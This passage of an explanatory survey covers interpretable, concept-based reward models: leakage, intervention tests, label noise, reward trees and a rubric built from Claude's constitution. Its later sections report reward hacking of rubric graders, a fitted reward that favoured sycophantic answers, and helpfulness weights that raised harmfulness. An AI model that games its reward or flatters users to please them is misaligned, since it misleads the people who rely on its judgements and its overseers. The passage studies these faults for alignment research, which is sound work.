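| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, one score was almost as useful as ten. The correct labels for the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80, but its jointly trained score gave 0.44, so the score must have contained a lot of other information about the patient's knee.

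Sequential training leaks too, although it looked much safer because the concept function never sees the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, where the task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only the scores for "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". The second step should have had to guess, but it got 69% right.

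This is possible because the score for "is a four" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so the scores partly sort the remaining digits by shape. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the images into far fewer dimensions that preserves some of their arrangement. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries, and it increased with the number of concepts.

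Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another of their tests, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had labelled concepts for only two of them. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The correct labels for the two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also contained information about the third number. Similarly, a jointly trained robot without a concept for the notebook could raise its nearness score whenever the mug passes over the notebook. Its reward would be more accurate, but the score would no longer measure only nearness to the laptop.

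Some researchers therefore see a use for leakage (e.g. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled and the list of concepts is incomplete, but that information about one concept in another concept's score is always undesirable.

### Measuring leakage

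Accuracy can't reveal leakage, so *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares how much information the scores and the correct labels contain. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score gives about the final answer, beyond what the correct label gives. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that the scores give about each other, beyond what the correct labels give about each other.

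In a simplified version of the polite example, every answer is polite, half are long, and people approve of exactly the long ones. The correct label is always "polite", so it gives no information about which answers people approve of. The score is either 0.81 or 0.79, which is enough to identify the approved answers and so gives 1 bit of information. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, even though the concept accuracy is 100%.

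Parisini and colleagues name four main causes of leakage: an incomplete list of concepts, too little training on the concept labels, a second step of the wrong form, and concept representations that can hold too much information. A weighted sum could have the wrong form if the owner minds tilt only when the mug is full. The tilt scores could then depend on how full the mug is.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead tests how well the scores predict the final answer. It starts with the concepts least related to the answer and, as it adds the others, compares how well the learned scores and the correct labels predict it. If the learned scores predict it better, the difference counts as leakage. The paper gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it classify a person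 as male.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini and colleagues' measures to four kinds of bottleneck. An ordinary bottleneck had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052. A Concept Embedding Model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, had 0.098, and a probabilistic model had 0.108. The fourth model scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts. These results come from a single random seed.

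All of these measures treat the concept labels as correct. If the people who label politeness tend to call long answers polite, a score with the same bias will show no leakage.

Laguna and Vogt, who worked on the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, also co-wrote *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). However, the reward model's main results include only concept and preference accuracy, not leakage. Measuring leakage is especially important when training is joint.

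### What the remedies cost

Independent training is the simplest fix. The second step is trained only on correct labels, so it never learns that 0.81 and 0.79 mean different things. On the x-rays, this raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44. But a robot or chatbot still receives slightly more reward for 0.81 than for 0.79, and it can exploit even a small difference.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes that difference. Parisini and colleagues consider a bottleneck free of leakage by definition if it uses independent training and these hard scores. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the images. The mistakes in a hard score can also contain information. For example, a politeness score that marks rude answers as polite whenever they are long still favours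 length.

The harm from using hard scores depends on the concept. In the test with three numbers, correct yes-or-no labels gave an AUC of 0.875 instead of 0.999, but the lost accuracy had come from leakage. For nearness, rounding discards information the owner wants the robot to use, since a path with a nearness of 0.45 would get the same score as one with 0.05. Several levels, such as far, near and very near, might be a reasonable compromise.

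A side channel, an unnamed output for whatever the named concepts leave out, is meant to keep that extra information out of the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a third, unlabelled output for the missing number. It didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the two named ones. They also tried forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated, but this didn't stop leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other.

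Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, provide figures for how much accuracy is at stake. Their models identified bird species, animals and combinations of facial attributes:

| Type of bottleneck | Birds | Animals | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per concept, joint training | 75.3% | 90.0% | 28.3% |
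| One score per concept, sequential training | 73.0% | 89.8% | 29.7% |
| A list of numbers per concept, joint training | 80.0% | 88.9% | 35.1% |

Sequential training lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on birds but didn't lower it on faces. The lists of numbers helped most with faces, where the model had only six of the eight attributes that define the classes. Extra information in the scores is also most useful there, so the gain in accuracy may well come from leakage.

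### Replacing the scores with correct labels

The intervention test checks whether the second step uses the concepts as their names suggest. An experimenter replaces some predicted scores with correct labels and measures whether the final output improves.

The leaky polite score fails this test. Both answers are polite, so the experimenter sets both scores to 1, which removes the difference of 0.02. The reward previously predicted people's choices 73% of the time, but now its predictions are no better than chance. If correct information about politeness makes the predictions worse, the reward must have relied on something else in the score.

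The independently trained x-ray model passes this test, since replacing all ten of its concept scores with correct labels reduces its error from 0.44 to 0.16. Its second step therefore uses the concepts properly, and most of its error comes from predicting them badly. The test is fairly easy for this model because its second step was trained on correct labels.

Passing doesn't show that the first step looks at the right evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* mapped which parts of a photograph influenced each bird concept. For "wing pattern", the whole bird mattered, with independent as well as joint training. The researchers add that their mapping methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. (The paper is also confusing about intervention tests. Its text describes joint and sequential models as worse than independent ones, while the caption of the accompanying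 graph describes them as better.)

A model can also be trained to do well on intervention tests. Concept Embedding Models, for example, are trained with some of their scores randomly replaced by correct labels, so that they respond well to corrections later. Parisini and colleagues found that this causes another form of leakage, which they call alignment leakage. They still regard performance under intervention as the only robust indicator that a concept bottleneck is interpretable, and report that their leakage scores predict it well.

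A developer could run the same test on a reward model by replacing its concept scores with human labels and checking whether it predicts people's choices better. If it doesn't, the scores may be leaking, or the list of concepts may be too short. The developer should therefore also compare the result with a reward fitted directly to the human labels.

### Wrong and entangled labels

Even without leakage, the quality of a concept's labels limits how accurate its score can be. People who like an answer overall tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. This could partly explain the strong correlation between the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2. But correct answers are also usually more helpful, and researchers can't separate the two explanations from the ratings alone. To do so, they could have different people rate each concept, or include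 answers written to be correct but useless.

When two concepts are correlated, the network can score one by recognising the other. *reward-lens* compared the directions that represent helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity inside two reward models and found substantial overlap. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the overlaps ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. Laguna and colleagues warn against relying blindly on a language model's embeddings, after finding that Llama-3 8B's already correlated strongly with their concepts.

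Some labels are wrong. Penaloza and colleagues randomly flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the concept labels in their training data, and performance fell by as much as 25%. Their fix, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that a label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct. The model samples a guess for each concept and learns from the label only when the two differ.

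If the model gives the recorded label a probability of p, ordinary training changes the score in proportion to 1 − p, while CPO changes it on average in proportion to (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so CPO pushes p toward 1 much less strongly. At p = 0.1, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so a wrong label that the model gives a low probability still has almost its full effect.

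Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than ordinary ones. The proof relies on CPO's updates being smaller, however, and simply halving the ordinary updates would satisfy it too. Their experiments are better evidence. In one, they imitated realistic mistakes in the bird data by confusing related labels, such as brown and red wings:

| Concept groups with altered labels | Species accuracy, ordinary | Species accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, ordinary | Concept AUC, CPO |
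|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

(A sentence beside these results calls CPO "significantly less robust" to noise, which is evidently a slip.)

CPO lost only two percentage points of species accuracy at the highest noise level, but its concept AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. The model could still recognise most birds from scores that had largely stopped matching the concepts they were named after, which strongly suggests leakage. For a reward that people are supposed to read, concept AUC matters more than species accuracy, and CPO helped only modestly with it.

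Halo effects are harder to correct than random mistakes because they bias the labels in the same direction. If most labellers mark long answers as polite, CPO will also learn to treat length as politeness, because it treats the labels as more accurate than the model's predictions.

### Whether person and machine share the concept

So far, we have judged the machine's score by how well it matches the person's concept. A robot can also go wrong by assuming that the person has a concept she lacks. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

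Their longer example is about Alice, who wants a coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through buildings that she wrongly thinks are locked. So she goes to the restaurant, and a robot watching her infers that she prefers fast food.

The usual method assumes that Alice understands her surroundings and calculates the probability of each possible reward given her behaviour. Rane and colleagues calculate the probability of each combination of a reward and a construal, the simplified picture of the situation that she plans with. In an example with invented numbers, Alice makes two trips when the bakery is in the courtyard and chooses the restaurant both times. On a third trip, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. 95% of the time, she takes the best option she knows of.

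| What Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

A robot that considers only the left column concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. If it considers both columns and starts with no opinion, it gives the bakery a probability of about 90%.

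The researchers tested this in three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that looked solid but had gaps, called notches. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred pink but hadn't noticed the notches, so she reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The usual method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods did about equally well when the person understood notches.

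The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred. In the hardest case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated more strongly with the joint method's (0.97) than with the usual method's (0.76). This is weak evidence about how people reason in general, because there were only four cases and the instructions told participants that travellers might overlook the notches.

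The robot's problem was also unusually easy because the researchers had programmed the only two possible construals. They acknowledge that their simple model would clearly be insufficient for real situations, which have countless features.

The same mistake can happen with the mug. A guest carries it over a closed laptop that she takes for a tray, and the robot lowers the weight on nearness. Its nearness score is accurate, but the guest wasn't using that concept. Asking her to label a few scenes would expose the misunderstanding, since she would answer "no" when asked whether the mug was near a laptop. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues extend the argument to AI in general. They argue that people and machines have to align their concepts before they can try to align their values.

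### Reading concepts out of a finished reward model

Researchers also try to explain trained reward models that have no built-in bottleneck. *reward-lens* compared two ways to find the parts of a reward model that matter. Linear attribution splits the final reward into the amounts each part adds directly. Patching replaces one part's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one, runs the model again and measures the change in reward.

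Attribution and replacement ranked the 64 parts differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, which suggests that attribution does not identify causes. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the part with the largest attribution was in the last layer and added 5.6 to the reward, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a part of the first layer changed the reward by about 30. According to the paper, other parts can compensate when a late one changes, whereas everything downstream depends on the early layers. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations are not reliable.

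These results are a good reason to distrust explanations based on attribution alone, but they don't show whether a concept-based reward is readable. The 64 parts are unnamed pieces of a network. In a concept bottleneck, the reward depends only on the named scores, so no other part can compensate once a score has changed. ArmoRM has this structure in its last step, but *reward-lens* examined the network that produces the scores, using an average of the 19 concept directions. Its findings therefore concern how that network computes the scores, which is where leakage starts.

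Some after-the-fact explanations pass a causal test. When *reward-lens* added a direction for "agreement" to Skywork's internal state, the reward rose almost linearly with the amount added. The effect was about 300 times smaller in ArmoRM, though ArmoRM's rewards are also on a much smaller scale.

Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, can also help interpret a finished reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing a language model's answers before and after training from human feedback. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features and looks for those that are unusually active in answers known to exploit the original reward. The paper reports a correlation of 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards, and over 90% precision in identifying the features responsible for the exploitation.

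This method can find a shortcut that nobody thought to list as a concept. But people still have to name each feature afterwards, and they could easily give the name "polite" to one that responds to long, polite answers.

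## What can people do with a reward they can read?

If every concept score measures what its name says, the mug's owner can tell from the weights on nearness and tilt, −2 and −1, what counts in the reward and how much. She can also use the weights to predict which path the robot will take, and she can correct the reward by changing a weight, in the hope that the robot will behave more as she wants.

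These are separate skills. She may know both weights and still wrongly predict that the robot will take path B if she hasn't noticed a vase in the way. A correction can also fail even when she has read the reward perfectly. If she doubles the weight on tilt to −2, the robot still takes path B, because B's reward is −1.4 and A's is −1.8, and it tilts the mug as much as before. If she lowers the weight below −3, the robot switches to path A and carries the mug over the laptop.

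### Reading and predicting

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argued that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they understand where its reward differs from theirs. They proposed an experiment to compare many ways of explaining a reward. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported the results. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well however many features there were, but giving all or nearly all of it also increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next best for understanding, and they also reduced workload with complex rewards.

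So people understood the reward less well when it had more concepts, though stating it plainly still explained it well. This is encouraging for rewards with two concepts, but less so for ArmoRM, which has 19.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured reading and predicting separately. For reading, participants ranked features by importance, and the researchers compared every pair in that ranking with the true order:

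feature ranking = pairs in both rankings / pairs in either ranking

If the true order is nearness, tilt, speed and someone answers nearness, speed, tilt, the two rankings share two ordered pairs out of four different ones, so the score is 0.5. For predicting, participants drew the path they thought would earn the most reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best path) − R(person's path)) / (R(best path) − R(worst path))

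This score is one minus the ratio of the regret to the largest possible regret. In the earlier example, the best path is worth −0.9 and the worst −1.9, so someone who draws path A, worth −1.7, has a regret of 0.8 out of a possible 1.0 and scores 0.2.

The participants had to cross a 5-by-5 grid in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The researchers measured each map's complexity, which is how many bits of information about the squares it preserved, and its distortion, which is the average squared error when predicting a square's reward from its region.

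Two maps can be equally complex but differ greatly in distortion. Take four squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A map that groups the two good squares and the two bad ones has a distortion of 0.01. A map that groups 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 has a distortion of 0.82, because both regions average zero. Each map has two equal regions, so its complexity is 1 bit. The researchers included bad groupings, such as vertical strips that had little to do with the reward, to vary complexity and distortion separately.

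Fifty-one people took part online, and the analysis included 45 of them. Each participant saw one grid with random rewards and one where the reward fell with distance from the best square. The table gives rank correlations.

| | Random rewards | Rewards falling with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and reported workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

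The very strong correlations for feature ranking partly result from the setup, since nobody can rank two squares that the map has merged. The weaker correlations for best demonstration are more informative because participants also had to plan a route.

A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours instead of squares. People again ranked the features better when distortion was lower, but distortion had no significant relationship with the quality of their routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect this was because the pictures were more complicated.

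Seeing more than one kind of information about an agent may help people predict its behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward into types, some saw maps of where it was focusing, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

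### When concepts help people play better

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explained an agent's moves using concepts, then tested whether the explanations helped people play better. Each concept had to relate to the goal of the game and apply in many situations. In chess, "king safety" would qualify, but "knight in A4" would not. The experiments used the board game Connect 4 and the video game Lunar Lander. The Connect 4 concepts included blocking an opponent's win. In Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the concepts included the lander's position, speed and tilt.

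Formulas matched concepts to situations in the games, and a template turned the matching concepts into sentences. A network learned to retrieve the right sentence for each move, which it did about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander. The same network could also identify which moves should earn a learning agent a bonus. In Connect 4, an agent with these bonuses reached a similar win rate in about 200,000 fewer training steps than one without them, although the researchers still had to set the size of each bonus.

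In the user studies, participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent play, with or without explanations, and then played three more. Among 75 participants in five groups, concept explanations improved Connect 4 scores significantly more than no explanation, a statement of the move, or a statement of the move and its estimated value.

Lunar Lander was harder to explain, because the agent acts many times a second and several concepts apply to almost every action. A full explanation might be that firing the left engine brings the lander closer to the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. In a study of 105 participants in seven groups, these explanations did not help. The successful version kept only the urgent concepts and merged repeated actions, for instance by telling people that the agent would alternate its engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. It did significantly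 better than the full explanations and all three comparisons without concepts. Neither filtering nor merging alone produced a significant improvement.

This is consistent with the reward-explanation studies' finding that too many concepts can make an explanation useless. But the score was the average reward per move under the reward function that Das and colleagues had used to train their agents. That function included bonuses for the concepts in the explanations, so participants could raise their scores by copying the kinds of move they had heard recommended. Participants weren't asked to predict the agent's next move or to identify a fault in its reward.

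### Rewards in the form of a tree

Like a weighted sum, a tree of yes-or-no tests is a readable form of reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned such trees in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. A tree for the mug might first test whether the mug is within 30 cm of the laptop and, if so, give a reward of −2 for that step. Otherwise, it would test whether the mug tilts by more than 20 degrees, giving −1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A path with three steps near the laptop and two tilted steps elsewhere would have a total reward of −8. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can easily make tilt matter only in certain places, but the reward jumps at every threshold.

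The method uses preference comparisons to estimate a total value for each trajectory, then spreads this evenly over the steps. It grows a tree by adding tests that separate valuable steps from poor ones, then removes those that don't improve its predictions enough to justify a bigger tree. When the answers came from a known true reward, about 600 comparisons were enough for each of the four simulated tasks, which would take a person about an hour. New agents trained on the learned reward did as well as an agent trained on the true reward on two tasks, and slightly worse on the other two.

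The researchers then collected comparisons from 62 people. The learned rewards worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, but failed for driving a car to a goal and crossing a maze to reach food. The trees made both failures fairly easy to diagnose.

The top of the car's tree sensibly gave a high reward for being close to the goal. Further down, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of its starting position and sometimes rewarded it for facing away from the goal. In the clips, the car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily. Most successful drives therefore went straight ahead, and the method wrongly inferred that people wanted this. One late attempt, in which the car drove straight on with the goal behind it, still ranked in the top tenth under the learned reward.

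The maze tree had a similar fault, and both are cases of causal confusion. Most runs that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the tree gave the whole top third a high reward and the agent gained nothing by going further.

Another failure came from fixing the reward too early. When one person gave comparisons while the lander was still learning, the first tree rewarded the lander for being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training gave the person time to react to this. The next tree penalised fast descents, and the lander touched down softly.

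Bewley and Lecue read these trees themselves, already knowing which agents had failed. The 62 participants only compared clips, so the study doesn't show whether other people would have spotted the faults, or spotted them in advance. The tests in the trees were readable because they used quantities such as distance and speed. If the agent had learned from a camera, the tree would have been full of thresholds on individual pixels.

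Even a reward that looks sensible needs checking against someone's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a specified reward is correct, and proposes a measure of how well it matches what a person prefers.

### Turning a constitution into weights

Gaebler and colleagues ran the most extensive test of correcting a reward. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric, a list of behaviours with instructions for scoring each. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item scores how far a clever argument moves an answer towards breaking an absolute rule, from 0 for no wavering to 2 for treating the argument as potentially decisive.

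The researchers wanted each item to cover one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. They replaced an item for political balance with separate items for liberal and conservative arguments, which distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither. They also scored overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same answers repeatedly to find inconsistent items, which other AI agents then rewrote.

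This produced 329 items. Many described behaviour that rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers kept only 89. They kept an item if its scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no label that is "yes" 10% of the time, or if they planned to change its weight.

Three models took part: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each scored candidate answers on the 89 items. It then read the full constitution, picked the best answer, removed it, picked the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. To fit the weights on the item scores, the researchers applied the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule to rankings. At every step, the chance of picking answer i is

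P(i) = e^(r(i)) / Σ e^(r(j)), summed over the answers that remain

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with a probability of 0.67, and the next best then beats the last with a probability of 0.73. The correct full ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.49. Each model provided 800 rankings in total, covering political questions, harmful requests, feedback on writing, and job recommendations. (Seven of GPT-OSS's contained an answer with incomplete grades.)

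No person labelled the concepts. People wrote the constitution, but language models split it into items, scored the answers and ranked them. Gemma supplied both the scores and the rankings. If it scores confident answers as more honest than they are, the same error can affect its rankings, and the fitted reward will look better than it is.

### Changing the weights by hand

To change a model's behaviour, the researchers adjusted a few of the reward's weights, picked the candidate answer with the highest new reward for each of 1,000 prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers. They kept the prompts and candidates the same, so only the reward differed.

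For political lean, the adjusted reward was

r′ = r + (β/2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the candidates, and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose β is 1 and σ is 2. An answer that scores 3 for conservative argument and 1 for liberal argument gains 2, while its mirror image loses 2. A balanced answer keeps its reward.

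The questions covered 25 American political topics, seven of which the researchers left out of training. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer better, on a scale from −3 to 3. Raising β made all three models' answers more conservative, including on the seven new topics. The range was comparable to the spread among existing language models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread.

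This is less surprising than it sounds, since some of the candidate answers were written to argue one side strongly, and a model that imitates conservative answers will presumably become more conservative. The transfer to new topics and what happened to the model's other behaviour are more informative.

The researchers also raised the weights on four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left the weights on harm unchanged. The prompts were harmful requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one. Both helpfulness and harmfulness rose, as expected when the two conflict, including for kinds of harm that the training had left out. A developer can therefore choose how much safety to give up for helpfulness by raising one set of weights, without collecting new preferences, but this doesn't remove the trade-off.

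The political and helpfulness changes were mostly independent. Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, particularly a strongly conservative Gemma model. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored lower than their original versions.

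The sycophancy experiment is a better example of finding and correcting a fault. A sycophantic model changes its judgement to please the user, even though Claude's constitution explicitly discourages this. The weight that the researchers fitted to Gemma's rankings was nevertheless positive. Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A developer could spot Gemma's sign at once in the list of weights, as the mug's owner could spot the +1 on tilt. (One weight can mislead when items overlap, so the sign alone doesn't prove that Gemma favoured sycophantic answers.)

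A grader can't recognise sycophancy from a single answer, because praise for a good poem may be deserved. The researchers therefore removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and scored how far the opinion had shifted its judgement. They penalised shifts towards and away from the user's opinion equally, because penalising only shifts towards it could have taught the model to contradict people in order to seem independent.

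They tested the result by asking each model to rate a piece of writing out of five after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the ratings in these two cases for all three models. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. With the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison, but it didn't disappear. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to grading mistakes.

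The paper plots the political, helpfulness and sycophancy effects but doesn't state their sizes. Every setting had just one training run. A language model judged politics, helpfulness and harm, so people might not notice the same changes.

### When a missing concept is useful

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a readable reward resists bad labels. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women held at least 90% of one job and at most 10% of the other. Each description came in two versions, with a female or a male name and matching pronouns. They reversed a share of the preferences that went against the gender stereotype, varying that share from none to all. They then fitted the rubric reward and five ordinary neural reward models to the altered preferences, and used each reward to train a language model.

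With the ordinary reward models, more bias in the preferences led to substantially more stereotyped recommendations. The stereotyping also spread to movie recommendations, which the training hadn't included. With the rubric reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

The rubric includes an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but not for which group benefits. A weight on this item can penalise or reward unequal treatment, but it can't favour men for one job and women for another. This is the reverse of the notebook problem, because the missing concept makes it harder for the reward to learn a stereotype. The reward could still learn the stereotype through other items that happen to correlate with it.

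The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the bias made up a smaller part of its data. The rubric's weights came from 200 job preferences and 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, whereas the neural models' extra training used only 400 job preferences. A fairer test would use the same mixture of data for both kinds of reward.

### Exploiting a rubric

All these experiments involved choosing from a few prepared answers: two for each job question, usually four for each harmful request, five for each piece of writing and nine for each political question. Reinforcement learning is a much harder test, because the model keeps writing new answers, and some of them score well by mistake.

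Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to 1% of answers. The chance that at least one of four answers wrongly gets full marks is about 4%, but among 500 answers it is over 99%. Training can also make such answers more common once the model has found them. Raising the reward without improving the behaviour it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

There is already evidence that this happens with rubrics. Gaebler and colleagues cite *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which found that models can exploit rubric items graded by language models. They also cite *Reward bias substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) on a related problem, where suppressing a single bias can shift training towards another behaviour that also earns reward. They acknowledge that any behaviour missing from their own rubric could become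 a proxy in this way, and that they haven't tested their rewards under stronger optimisation.

A plausible item can easily go wrong. An early version of the sycophancy item, for example, checked for features such as praise. A model penalised for these could have stopped giving deserved praise and still changed its verdicts to suit the user just as often.

Repeated grading is the easiest defence against grading errors. Averaging four independent gradings halves the standard deviation of the grader's random errors, for example from one point to half a point. But if the grader consistently overrates confident answers, the average will too, and a model in training will probably learn to exploit that error.

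Another defence is to fix the sign of each weight, so that desirable behaviours can't receive a negative weight and undesirable ones can't receive a positive one. This would have prevented Gemma's reward from giving sycophancy a positive weight, even if nobody had inspected it. The researchers repeated their analyses with fixed signs and got similar results. On the harmful requests, the rankings agreed with those of leading neural reward models nearly as well as they had without fixed signs, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. However, fixing the signs doesn't help with behaviour that no item covers, or with answers that fool the grader.

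The main reason to use a long constitution instead of ten general concepts is that it leaves out fewer items that matter. But each added item gives the model another grader to exploit and the developer another weight to read. In the user studies, people understood rewards less well as the number of features grew. Grouping the items might help, as abstractions did in those studies, and the rubric already has eight broad families. However, one total for "avoiding harm" could hide a single item with the wrong sign, a mistake the developer needs to see. The researchers found Gemma's positive weight in an experiment about sycophancy, where they had reason to look at it. Nobody has tested whether a developer who reads all 89 weights without such a hint would notice it.
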